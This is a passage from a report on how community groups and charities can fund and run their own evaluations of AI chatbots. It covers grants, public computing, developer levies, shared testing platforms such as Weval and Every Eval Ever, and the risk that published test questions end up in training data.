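Money can't be the only obstacle, because small tests seem rare even though some are cheap. The Tenants' Union tested three free chatbots with one question, and a charity whose own staff and volunteers do the work could run the full tenancy test for as little as $117 in cash. Yet Adan and colleagues searched more than 200 possible sources and found only 12 suitable African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Some groups may have run tests without publishing them, but the number is still low.

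Skills and time may be scarcer than money. A group with a grant can hire a programmer in London but may not find one who reads a language with 2,000 speakers. An adviser with a full caseload can't always take on extra work, even for extra pay. Some groups can't get access to the product they need to test, and others don't know that a chatbot's confident-sounding legal advice may be wrong. Money can pay for some training and staff cover, but each of these obstacles needs a different kind of help.

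A shortage of data doesn't fully explain why some languages have few AI tools. Occhini and colleagues found that, besides the languages AI already serves well, more than a thousand have enough text, recordings or other records to support language technology. Of these, 597 have fewer than three models or other language tools. The cause could be a lack of money, but it could equally be a lack of organisation or outside interest.

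Some communities may not want a test yet. Where fewer than one person in ten uses AI, a health association may have more urgent things to pay for. Occhini and colleagues warn that a language can be ready for AI without its speakers wanting it, and that only direct consultation can establish whether they do. The lack of a test is a problem only if community members use the system, or others use it to make decisions about them.

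Developers could run tests for many groups more cheaply than the groups could run their own. If a company spent $100,000 on shared software and $2,000 on each of 200 languages, it would pay $500,000, or $2,500 per language. Two hundred separate $10,000 tests would cost $2 million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so the company's tests would cost less than a tenth of a cent per user.

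These tests would catch basic failures, such as replying in the wrong language or missing a medical emergency, in places that could never afford their own test. But $2,000 wouldn't pay for much local consultation, so the company would probably rely on translated questions. The Collective Intelligence Project doubts that companies can build tests for every context and subject. It would be sensible for developers to test for failures that matter everywhere, while communities concentrate on questions outsiders wouldn't think to ask.

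A funded test may also reflect the values of a community's leaders rather than its members. Funders usually deal with directors, officials or elders, who may choose the questions and recruit the graders. A language academy might insist on the standard form of a language even when few people speak that form at home. Occhini and colleagues describe this pattern in language technology, where developers favour Modern Standard Arabic over Darija, the everyday Arabic of most Moroccans.

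Outsiders can rarely tell whose views a test represents. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 benchmarks and found that only 8 reported details about their annotators, such as origin or education. More money could make this problem worse if an unrepresentative committee uses it to publish an official-looking score. A group can reduce the risk by choosing some graders at random from its members and reporting their ages, dialects and education.

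### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Counting missing tests can't show which obstacle matters most, because all the explanations predict that small and poor groups will have fewer tests. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when somebody removes one obstacle at a time.

| Main obstacle | What a group would probably do with $5,000 | Other evidence to look for |
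|---|---|---|
| Money | Finish a test it had already planned | Many more tests where grants are available |
| Skills | Start a test but get stuck on the technical work | A free engineer helps more than cash of the same value |
| Staff time | Delay the test or hand it to a consultant | Paid cover for advisers helps more than free software |
| Access to the product | Test a substitute through an API | Tests appear soon after a company opens access |
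| Demand | Ask to spend the money on something else | Interest rises as more members use AI |
| Influence over developers | Publish a test that no company uses | More tests but no improvement in the models |

A funder could compare money with skills by randomly dividing interested groups into three. One set would get $5,142 in cash, another would get an engineer and other help worth the same amount, and the rest would get nothing until the study ended. If 20% of groups finish a test without help and 40% finish with it, the formula for comparing two models' pass rates gives the number needed in each set:

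n = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 79

The study would need 237 groups, and the two kinds of help, cash and an engineer, would cost about $812,000, not including the researchers' time. That is roughly 7% of what Wu and colleagues estimate multilingual benchmarks cost over four years. The study could show whether help works, but it would detect a difference between cash and an engineer only if that difference were large. Telling a 40% completion rate from a 50% one would take about 384 groups for each kind of help.

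Finding out whether developers respond to test results would require a different study. Languages with good tests may improve faster because companies were already interested in them, so comparing tested and untested languages would be misleading. Researchers could write tests for 40 languages and send developers the results for a random 20. A year later, they would test the next models in all 40 languages, using new, unpublished questions so that memorisation couldn't explain any gains. If gains vary between languages with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 16 languages in each group would be enough to detect an extra gain of 5 points. The researchers would still have to report dangerous errors in any language immediately, which would make the comparison slightly less clear.

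Checking whether leaders speak for members is much cheaper. A community could ask 30 randomly chosen members to each grade ten answers that its committee had already graded. At five minutes an answer and $12 an hour, the 300 readings would cost $300. If the members and the committee preferred different models, the community would find out before publishing a result in everyone's name.

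## Grants and public funding

A cash grant can pay for an adviser's time, the largest cost in a tenancy test. But most grants for work on AI in late 2026 support campaigning, academic research or new AI tools. The few that could cover a community's own test start at more than ten times the $5,142 needed. Governments also offer free computing, which would cut the cost of the test by about 1%.

### Four kinds of subsidy

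| Kind | Who applies | Who decides | What it can buy | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | The group, or a registered charity on its behalf | The funder's staff or a panel | Anything in the agreed budget, including staff time | One to three years |
| Voucher | The group | The funder approves suppliers and the group picks one | A set amount of a supplier's work | One job |
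| Free public computing | Usually a researcher or a company | Technical reviewers | Machine time, sometimes with model access and advice | One to twelve months |
| Fee or duty on developers | The group applies to the body that holds the money; under a duty, nobody applies | That body, or the company if it hires its own tester | Outside tests | As long as the law stands |

A voucher suits a group that knows what to ask but has nobody to program the test. Fifteen hours of an engineer's time, worth $900, would cover the technical work in the low tenancy case. The funder checks each supplier once, so the groups have little to prove. But the voucher wouldn't pay an adviser to write questions, and the funder's approved suppliers might not include anyone who reads the group's language.

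Some funders lend their own staff instead. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator* describes a year-long programme, launched in January 2025 with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development, for eight nonprofits in health, agriculture and education. The nonprofits worked with the fund's technical teams and used a playbook on AI evaluation. All eight were building AI tools, so the scheme wouldn't have helped a charity whose clients use ChatGPT.

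### Two funds that pay for some evaluation

Humanity AI (2026), a $500 million, five-year initiative founded by ten American foundations, comes closest to funding tests by communities. Between 10 September and 21 October 2026, it invited applications for $10 million in grants. Its *Open Call for Proposals* gives "Evaluations that center overlooked communities" as an example of eligible work. The call excludes projects that mainly promote AI tools or teach people to use them, and research that doesn't advance community leadership.

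Each grant is between $75,000 and $1 million and lasts up to three years, so the $10 million will support between 10 and 133 projects. The lead organisation needs 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities, though an individual can apply through a charity that has it. Projects must concern education, arts and culture, or work and the economy. A teachers' association fits easily, but a tenants' charity would have to argue that housing is part of the economy. The fund gives priority to open-weight models where a model is central to the project, which could count against a proposal to test the commercial apps that renters use.

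The $75,000 minimum is far more than one tenancy test needs, even with regular updates. Retesting one changed product costs about $410, including a day of an adviser's time. With four retests a year for three years, the low tenancy case would cost about $10,100 in total. Seven groups could apply together for $75,000, cover these costs, and have about $4,300 left for roughly 140 hours of coordination.

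None of the descriptions of Humanity AI's earlier awards mentions testing an AI system. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 for work such as policy research, journalism and civil rights advocacy. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, which will begin by bringing communities together in libraries to discuss how they can influence AI. The autumn call lists evaluation as an example of work it could fund, and the awards will show whether any evaluation gets funded.

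The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* includes one grant that is clearly for evaluation. Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch organisation, received €179,400 over two years, about a tenth of the total. It will develop and test a method for evaluating chatbots that answer the public's questions for government bodies, and set up an independent commission to consider the value judgments involved. The grant also pays for training and case studies on discrimination by algorithms.

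This award goes to a specialist group, Algorithm Audit, rather than to a chatbot's users, though they could benefit from its method. Most of the other grants support campaigning, legal action or investigations. One grant is closer to everyday use of AI, funding the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance to study how sex workers use it. The study could produce realistic test questions, but the €120,000 grant also has to cover lobbying and training.

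### Grants for research and for using AI

British government money goes mainly to research on dangerous capabilities and on keeping AI systems under control. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply, but the fund concentrates on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. A separate programme on risks to society chose 20 projects and then closed to applications.

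A larger British scheme, *The Alignment Project*, funds research on how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security, including when they are trying to. Its first round gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*), an average of £450,000 each. A tenants' charity might be eligible for some of these schemes, but a test of an AI's advice about notice periods doesn't answer their research questions.

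Other funders help nonprofits adopt AI or build with it. The Packard Foundation, an American charity, is paying $142,500 for a year of advice to nonprofits on "if and how to use AI" (Packard Foundation, *The MERL Tech Initiative Inc*). *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) advertises $250,000 from LINGUA Africa for open data, models and applications in African languages. A language group could use that money to build a chatbot and still have no budget to check whether its answers are good.

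Funders could pay for evaluation at little extra cost. *$10 Million, 16 Nonprofits, and OpenAI Engineers* (Klein, 2026) reports that the GitLab Foundation chose 16 organisations in March 2026 for grants of $250,000 each. A test like the charity's would cost 2–9% of that amount. If the funder required a test and added the money for it, the group wouldn't have to choose between checking its tool and finishing it.

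### Free public computing

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, models and data from government agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024. The foundation is setting up a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

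Nonprofits can apply to the NAIRR Pilot, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the programme doesn't fund the research itself and expects applicants to already have money for it. *NAIRR Program*, from the US government supercomputing centre ALCF, adds that projects last 12 months and that applicants must use an institutional email address. An association that uses only Telegram and a Gmail account therefore can't apply.

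Europe's public supercomputers are mainly for companies and researchers. EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, limits one set of awards to industry and opens another to universities, research institutes, public authorities and industry. Neither includes charities or community associations, so a small group would probably need a university partner.

Companies that qualify can get access quickly. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) offers one to three months on a single system, with a short application form and a decision within two working days. LUMI, a European supercomputer, lists a larger tier of up to 50,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). At $2.50 an hour, that's worth $125,000, or about 24 tenancy tests at the low cost.

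A community needs very little computing to evaluate its AI. In the low tenancy case, answers and AI judges cost $67. Free computing from NAIRR would save the charity that $67, but if an adviser spent eight hours on the three-page proposal and an engineer spent ten getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, their time would cost $840, leaving the charity $773 worse off. It would also have to report on the project. The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* required two short updates and a three-page final report.

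The agent test has a bigger model bill, $1,104 in the low case, so free computing could save about $260 once the same 18 hours of work are counted. The charity would still have to build its practice benefits form. Free computing most clearly helps language groups that have trained their own models and need a machine to run them on. Many groups would get more from the free technical advice at Europe's 19 public AI centres, but EuroHPC JU (2026) describes it as support for startups and small companies.

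The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded service based at Northeastern University in Boston, removes some of the technical work. It runs large open-weight models on shared computers that researchers can use over the internet. Researchers can read a model's answers and also examine and change its internal calculations, for example to study why it confuses two kinds of lease. But the service needs a model's parameters, so it can't run the closed models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot.

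*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models are the safer choice for research, partly because companies can change closed ones. It cites a test of recognising prime numbers, on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

That is a good reason to date every result, but an open-weight model still isn't a substitute for the app renters use. Michaelov and colleagues accept that outsiders could evaluate closed products as a whole, including their filters and hidden instructions, if companies kept versions stable. Until then, a dated result is still useful to renters who use the product that week.

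### The cost of applying and waiting

Applications take time, and most of that time belongs to groups that get nothing. The full cost of a funded test is

full cost = C + A/q + R

where *C* is the cost of the test, *A* the cost of one application, *q* the share of applications that succeed and *R* the cost of reporting to the funder. If a tenth of applications succeed, groups together write ten applications for every test that gets funded.

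The table assumes 20 hours for an application and ten for reporting, both at $30 an hour. The 58% comes from the European AI & Society Fund, which renewed funding for 14 of 24 existing grantees. The 2% comes from the GitLab Foundation's 16 awards, for which Klein reports more than 800 applications.

| Applications that succeed | Application cost per funded test | Full cost of a $5,142 test |
|---|---|---|
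| 58% | $1,029 | $6,471 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $11,442 |
| 2% | $30,000 | $35,442 |

Spending $30,000 on applications may be tolerable for each $250,000 award, but it would be absurd for a $5,142 one. A fund for small tests would therefore need a very short application form. If each application took two hours and one in five succeeded, applications would cost $300 per funded test. The funder could check that each group is real and has a sensible plan, then choose the winners by lottery.

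Payment in arrears can prevent a group from taking up a grant it has won. The AI Security Institute normally pays its Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports reaching agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. If a charity spent £50,000 evenly over six months, it would need about £8,300 to cover the first month. The average charity in the £100,000 to £250,000 income band has a total income of about £13,400 a month. Humanity AI avoids this problem by paying upfront where it can.

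A short grant may also end just as the results go out of date. The tenants' charity needs about $1,650 a year for four single-product updates, and few funders have reason to open a new application round for that amount. Paying for three years of updates in the original grant would cost less than making the charity apply again each year.

Funders' priorities can also change what a test measures. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offered up to €150,000 in 2026 for work on how people think and talk about AI, but only in relation to data centres, jobs or young people's lives. A tenants' charity facing similar limits might write its questions about young renters to get the grant. The test would then leave out the charity's older clients, even though it was presented as covering all renters.

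### Which civil-society groups get the money

Large sums are available for civil society's work on AI, but the awards suit organisations with professional staff. The 14 European renewals average about €129,000 over two years. The unrestricted grants described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which a recipient could spend on evaluation, average about $307,000. Humanity AI's smallest grant is $75,000, while most American nonprofits have annual budgets under $50,000. A funder would reasonably hesitate to give one of these groups that much, and the group might struggle to spend it well.

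Established groups don't have secure funding either. The European AI & Society Fund ended support for ten of the 24 organisations it assessed. Only eight of the 14 it kept were made eligible for unrestricted money, and the other six have to spend their grants on agreed projects. Restricted grants make it hard to keep a programmer employed between projects, and a test is much harder to repeat after the person who wrote the software has left. Algorithm Audit used its earlier grant to hire more full-time staff, which let it take on several projects at once.

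Smaller groups would be easier to reach through an intermediary, such as a national association of advice charities. The association could apply for $75,000, use part to pay an engineer, and divide the rest into payments for advisers' time. It would decide which communities the testing covers, so it would need to publish how it chose them.

### Making developers pay

Developers could pay for outside tests through a legal duty or a levy. A duty would require a company to get its own product tested. A levy would require companies to pay into a fund, and an independent body would decide which tests to buy.

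New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using automated hiring tools that haven't had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). This creates demand for audits without a public grant programme. But the law applies to employers rather than model developers, and a jobseeker couldn't learn from these audits whether a chatbot gives good advice about dismissal.

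A duty also leaves the company free to choose its tester, unless the law provides otherwise. A tester that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If an independent body chooses the tester, that incentive is removed, and communities can propose questions the company would rather not ask.

A levy would also stop each group from waiting for another to pay, and it could be small. A thousand tests a year, each the size of the tenancy test, would cost about $5.1 million at the low estimate, or less than a cent for each of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week. Health tests in many languages would cost more, but even ten times as much would be about seven cents a user.

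The Alignment Project already channels company money through a public body. Cummings reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million, with further backing from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI's commitment would pay for about 1,460 tenancy tests. Competing companies can therefore contribute to one fund, but they do so voluntarily and might be less willing to pay for tests that embarrass them.

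A badly designed levy could hurt the communities it is meant to help. A flat fee of $50,000 would be negligible for Google, but it could stop a university or a group of volunteers from releasing a model for a small language. Charging a share of revenue above a threshold would avoid that. A company could also withdraw its product from a small country rather than pay, so countries would do better to act together.

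The body's independence is harder to secure. Companies would lobby over its budget and board, and a government that appoints the board could steer money towards tests that suit its politics. A minority whose language the state discourages may well trust a foreign foundation more than a national levy fund. Giving communities levy-funded vouchers would limit the board's power, since each community would choose its own questions and tester.

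Neither a levy nor a duty to test guarantees that a company will act on the results. Developers already leave many multilingual tests out of their release reports. A law could require them to reply publicly to each funded test within, say, 60 days and state which failures they will fix. This would use almost no public money, and it would give a group of 2,000 speakers an answer it has little power to demand on its own.

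## Shared platforms and shared results

A funder that paid 100 charities to run separate tenancy tests would also pay for somebody to set up similar software 100 times. A shared platform needs to be set up only once, and some platforms also pay for the models' answers. But answers, AI judges, technical work and hosting make up only 20–27% of the cost of a tenancy test, so even with a free platform, a charity would still have to cover the other 73–80%. Using finished results can save a group the whole cost, but only if somebody has already tested the questions it cares about.

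### Software, hosted services and finished results

Free software such as Inspect saves a group from writing its own program, but someone still has to install it, connect it to each model and pay for the answers. With a hosted service, the host runs the software and pays the AI companies instead. A group that uses finished results doesn't have to run anything, but a charity in a place with different tenancy law could reuse only the program and the more general criteria.

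Software is becoming easier to set up without a programmer. Willison (2026), in *smevals*, describes a small testing tool he built with the research lab Prime Radiant. The user tells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to read the tool's instructions and build the test. If this cut the technical work in the low tenancy case from 15 hours to five, it would save $600. But an adviser who can't read the program might not notice its mistakes, so she should compare a few dozen saved replies and grades with what she expected.

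### How Weval runs a test

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), one of Samiksha's partners, built Weval for people who know a subject but don't program. CIP's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes Weval as free and open, and gives the hypothetical example of a doctor in Mumbai whose chatbot attributes a well-nourished patient's joint pain to malnutrition and poor sanitation. The doctor could describe such cases and what a good answer should include, and Weval would test the most popular models on them.

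A contributor starts with a plain text file. For the Tenants' Union's question about a landlord who wants to move back in, it could look like this:

```
- id: owner-moving-in
  prompt: "My landlord texted me 41 days' notice because
    he wants to move back in. When do I have to leave?"
  should:
    - "Gives both notice periods, 60 and 90 days"
    - "Explains that the period depends on the lease"
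```

Each line under "should" is one criterion. The contributor can give some criteria more weight, cite a source or supply an example of a good answer. She can also add exact checks that a program can run without an AI judge, such as whether the reply contains the number 60. To test a conversation, she writes the user's messages in advance and leaves gaps for the model's replies. A domestic violence network could test several turns of counselling this way, but the scripted messages can't change in response to the model's replies.

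The contributor then tries the file in Weval's Sandbox Studio, an online editor that runs it against live models for free. There she can find and rewrite vague criteria. She can keep the results private, share them with colleagues or propose the test for Weval's public library through GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Once a test is in the library, Weval runs it automatically. A scheduled program checks for new or outdated tests, sends the questions to the models, passes the answers to the AI judges and saves the results in cloud storage. The public website displays the scores, and later runs can show whether a new version of a model performs worse than the previous one.

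By default, Weval uses two inexpensive open-weight judge models, Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-120B. They score how fully an answer meets each criterion on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. At GPT-OSS-120B's price, all 36,000 judge calls for the charity's 3,000 answers would cost about $8. Contributors can name other judges in the file.

The host pays for every run, so it has good reason to choose cheap judges. Running a library of 500 tests, with 50 questions each, on ten models once a month would require 250,000 answers. At the charity's average of about four cents an answer, that would cost roughly $10,600 a month. Before writing a large test, a group should therefore ask how many questions and repeats it can run for free.

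Even with automatic runs, the charity's advisers still have to read a sample of the new answers and explain any change to renters. Their time costs far more than generating the answers.

### Weval's users and funders

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has used Weval with several local partners. *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of its work in 2025, describes testing models on practical questions before Sri Lanka's local elections, with the local organisation Factum and grassroots groups. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local details. SimPPL used Weval to test advice on reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages, with questions reviewed by 20 medical professionals.

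For a test of political bias in the United States, CIP brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and more than 70% agreed across political groups on what counts as bias. A tenants' charity wouldn't need to consult that many people, but the example shows how much of the work happens before anyone uses the software.

These examples show that outside groups can use the platform, but the review doesn't give the number that have or the cost of running the platform. CIP reports that its evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025. It doesn't name any model that a company changed as a result, so outsiders can't check how much influence a Weval test has.

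Weval depends on CIP's continued funding. CIP's funders include Google.org, the Omidyar Network, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. CIP lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft Research as partners, and Anthropic is a partner in its tests of legal and agricultural advice in India. A community that publishes a comparison of these companies' products should tell its readers about the connection, although funding from a company's charitable arm doesn't make a test biased.

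The Collective Intelligence Project lists Weval among its projects. Its plans for 2026 included new subjects and a set of tests of truthfulness and impartiality that would run on the platform. Neither the listing nor the plans are a promise to keep a particular community's test running.

### The cost per group as more groups join

A platform spreads its fixed cost over its users. If each group runs one test a year, then

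cost per group = P/k + m + L

where *P* is the platform's fixed cost for the year, *k* is the number of groups, *m* is the model charge for one test and *L* is the cost of the group's own work. Only the first part falls as more groups join.

Suppose a platform costs $150,000 a year, enough for an engineer, hosting and some support. In the low tenancy case, the answers and AI judges cost $67. Writing questions, protecting privacy, reviewing answers and coordinating the work cost another $4,125. A charity working alone pays $5,142 in all.

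| Groups using the platform | Each group's share of the fixed cost | Total cost per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15,000 | $19,192 |
| 100 | $1,500 | $5,692 |
| 158 | $949 | $5,141 |
| 500 | $300 | $4,492 |
| 1,000 | $150 | $4,342 |

The platform saves money overall only once about 158 groups use it. However many join, the cost per group never falls below $4,192, because each group still pays for its own local questions and reviewers. A funder may pay the platform's costs so that groups can use it for free, but with ten groups the funder would spend $15,000 per group to replace $950 of technical work and hosting.

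The number of groups a shared platform needs to break even depends heavily on how hard the software is for a group to set up alone. In the high tenancy case, technical work and hosting cost $5,100, so 30 groups are enough. If coding agents cut the technical work in the low case to five hours, the platform would need 429 groups.

Sharing saves more when a test needs a specially built environment. If ten advice charities split the $2,400 cost of the technical work behind the practice benefits form, each would pay $240. They could also share many of the test claims.

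### Records that other people can reuse

Published scores are hard to reuse if nobody knows how the testers got them. The model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU in one report and 48.8% in another. The difference came from the testing software. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues use this example in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) to explain why they created a standard record for test results and a public database to hold them.

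Each record covers one run. It lists who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, which settings they used and what the score means, including whether a higher score is better (as on a test of accuracy) or worse (as on a test of toxicity). An optional second file holds each question, answer and grade. Converters produce these records automatically from the output of Inspect and two other popular tools.

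Batzner and colleagues report that the database includes 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research puts the number of results at about 230,000, an average of ten per model. Testing every model on every benchmark would produce about 50 million results, so the database covers less than 0.5% of the possible pairings. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the database as having more than 22,000 model results across 2,200 benchmarks, but the first figure is the number of models.

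The records are also incomplete. Averaged across the 31 formats in the database, only 23% of results include the temperature. A companion site, Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reports that 78% of results lack at least one detail needed to rerun the test. The database accepts incomplete results because a stricter rule would exclude most existing work. Readers can at least see from a blank field that two scores may not be comparable.

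Saving individual answers lets evaluators find errors that are hard to see in an average score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the new answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official answers from one model, Pythia, were empty and had received zeros. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and scored low but above zero. Anyone who reused only the official score would have copied the mistake.

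Hugging Face's Community Evals, launched in February (InfoQ, 2026), displays results where developers are likely to see them. A benchmark's page can host a leaderboard, and each model's page can show its scores. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* explains that anyone can submit a score by adding a small file to the model's folder. A badge shows whether the score is verified or comes from the community.

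This works well for a language group that has tested an open-weight model. It is less useful to the tenants' charity, because the closed models behind ChatGPT and Copilot have no folder on Hugging Face to hold the scores. A model's owner can also hide results on the model's page, according to Evaluation Cards. Every Eval Ever accepts results for closed models and keeps them in a database that the models' developers don't run.

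Every Eval Ever works best for written tests of a single model and only partly supports human preference judgments. A group whose members choose between pairs of answers, as Samiksha's workers did, may therefore have to publish some results separately.

### Reuse compared with smaller tests

In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever, argues that using each result from an expensive benchmark just twice could save more than every method of shrinking tests combined. It doesn't show a calculation, but readers can make one from its cost figures.

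If *k* groups would each have run the same test, sharing one run saves 1 − 1/k of the total cost, so two groups save 50%. Shrinking the test by a factor *f* saves 1 − 1/f, which is 50–71% on agent benchmarks (a factor of 2 to 3.5) and at least 99% on HELM (a factor of 100 to 200). No general method exists for shrinking benchmarks that require training new models, such as The Well, a collection of physics simulations. The coalition also puts PaperBench in this group.

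The table compares the two approaches when two groups would each have run the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Cost of two full runs | Saved by sharing one run | Saved by shrinking both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000–57,100 |
| PaperBench | $19,000 | $9,500 | $0 |
| The Well | $19,200 | $9,600 | $0 |
| Total for these three | $118,200 | $59,100 | $40,000–57,100 |
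| HELM | $200,000 | $100,000 | $198,000–199,000 |
| Total for all four | $318,200 | $159,100 | $238,000–256,100 |

The claim holds narrowly for the first three benchmarks and fails when HELM is included. It becomes stronger if more groups share each run: four groups would save 75%, which is more than shrinking the test saves on agent benchmarks but less than it saves on HELM. Groups can also do both by sharing the results of a smaller test.

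All these savings depend on someone otherwise having to repeat the test. IBM Research reports that reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever would cost up to $370,000, not including agents, reasoning models or repeated runs. Nobody would want to reproduce all of them, so the database hasn't saved anyone that amount.

Sharing the models' answers saves a community little, because the answers are a small part of the bill. The questions, criteria and human grades are much more valuable to another group, so the charity should publish its advisers' grades alongside the answers. A second charity could then check a new AI judge against those grades without paying anyone to read the answers again.

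Shared answers could also eventually make community tests smaller, by supplying the past results that a new tenancy test lacks. If several charities in the same state ran the same questions on different models and pooled the records, they could find and drop the questions that add little, while keeping any about rare, serious failures.

### Public questions in training data

Publishing questions lets others check and reuse them, but AI companies may also train models on them, deliberately or by accident. IBM Research warns that the risk grows when benchmarks keep the same questions year after year. Weval puts everything in its public library into the public domain, so anyone can copy a question for any purpose, and the contributor can't withdraw that permission.

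If a model has memorised a share *q* of the questions and passes all of those, its measured pass rate is

measured pass rate = q + (1 − q)p

where *p* is its pass rate on questions it hasn't seen. A model that would pass 70% of new tenancy questions scores 85% if it has memorised half the test. Renters who relied on the higher score would meet twice as many wrong answers as they expected.

Renters benefit if a company uses the questions to teach its model the correct notice periods. Training on them does harm when the model learns the published answers but still gets similar cases wrong, because the test then shows an improvement that renters don't experience.

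Keeping some questions private helps to tell these cases apart. The charity could publish 100 of its 200 questions, chosen at random, and keep the rest private. If a model had memorised the published half, it would score 100% on those and about 70% on the rest, a gap the charity would easily detect. But with 100 questions in each half and a pass rate near 80%, it couldn't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 16 points. It could also replace 50 published questions a year, which would cost about $500 in advisers' time.

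Outside testers can keep questions private while publishing the results. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their internal tests to independent organisations, which would run them on many companies' models. Communities could likewise let a university or national charity hold their questions. A company still receives the questions whenever somebody tests its model through an API, so the tester should choose terms of use that rule out training on them.

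### What the host decides

A platform's host chooses which tests to display. Weval asks that tests for its public library concern harm to the public, resistance to misinformation, the rule of law and democracy, or discrimination. A tenancy test would fit easily, but a language group that tests how well a model tells folk tales might have to publish its test elsewhere. The group could still use Weval's software.

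The default judges also affect the scores. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, comes from OpenAI, so by default an OpenAI model helps grade OpenAI's other models. For questions about culture, a bigger concern is that the judges may agree only weakly with community members, as in Samiksha. Different judges can be named in the file, but they would need to be checked too.

Free tools can tempt evaluators to skip consultation. Factum supplied the prompts for Weval's public test on Sri Lanka, but according to the test's description, Google's AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, assembled the rubrics. Such rubrics can be more accurate when they are based on a fixed set of sources, but local readers still need to check them.

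Weval also combines tests into broader leaderboards, which the Collective Intelligence Project presents as a way to bring together scattered local knowledge. But an average can hide a serious local problem. If a leaderboard gives 20 tests equal weight and a model's score on one small language falls from 80% to 20%, the model's overall score drops by only three points. A community that reports results should therefore link to the page for its own test.

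Every Eval Ever's written rules give its core maintainers the final decision on disputes and let contributors propose changes to the format. After the maintainers accept a record, any correction or retraction must be visible. When two scores conflict, the database keeps both.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and about 110 more commented less formally. Batzner and colleagues list benchmark creators, software developers, governance experts and people from industry among them, but no community organisations. This may be why the format records a model's settings in more detail than the backgrounds of the people who graded its answers. A host that wants communities to rely on its platform could reserve maintainer roles for community members and pay them for their time.

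### Private casework and platforms that close

A hosted service is poorly suited to confidential casework. Text uploaded to Weval passes through the platform, the companies whose models it tests and the companies that run its judges. The charity should therefore upload only questions that are invented or contain no personal details.

A group can also run its own copy of Weval, which is open-source, but it needs someone to install the software and has to pay for any commercial models it uses. To keep every question on its own computer, the group has to test a model that runs there and turn off automated grading, because the default judges run elsewhere. Advisers can then grade the saved answers themselves.

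Running a copy also helps groups test apps without an API. The program can put all the questions into one block of text, which a volunteer pastes into the app before copying the replies back into the program. This is much faster than typing 40 questions separately. But a chatbot answering 40 questions at once will probably give shorter answers than a renter would get, so the charity should also ask a few of the questions one at a time.

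Even well-known platforms can stop operating. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* lists the Open LLM Leaderboard, once a popular public ranking of open-weight models, among its archived projects. Other platforms continue but accept less new work. For example, inspect_evals stopped taking new code. A small community has little influence over these decisions, especially if it has never paid for the service.

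If CIP closed Weval, the open licences would let another organisation take over the software and the public tests without asking permission. That organisation would still have to find an engineer and pay for the runs, and it might not be able to recover results that CIP hadn't released. A funder could prepare for a closure by asking the host to keep six months of operating funds in reserve and to publish regular copies of its data.

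The charity can protect its work for almost nothing. After each run, it should download its questions, criteria, answers and grades, keep one copy and give another to a partner such as a university library. It can add the results that contain no private information to Every Eval Ever. If the platform closes, the charity will need a new way to run the test, but it will still have its questions and earlier scores.

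## Credits and free access from AI companies

AI companies sometimes let charities and shared platforms use their models for free. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer approved researchers about $1,000 in credits for using the company's own models. That is far more than the tenants' charity can use. In the low tenancy case, OpenAI's credits would pay for only $35 of the $5,142 total, whereas $1,000 in cash would pay for all the human review.

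### Credits for testing

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program fits a small community best. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, it is open to researchers at universities and other research organisations, and to nonprofits doing research, but not to nonprofits that want help running their services. A registered tenants' charity could reasonably describe its AI evaluation as research. An informal language group would have more trouble qualifying, because OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine. The *Researcher Access Program application* lists topics including AI's effects on different groups of people and models' performance in languages with little digital text.

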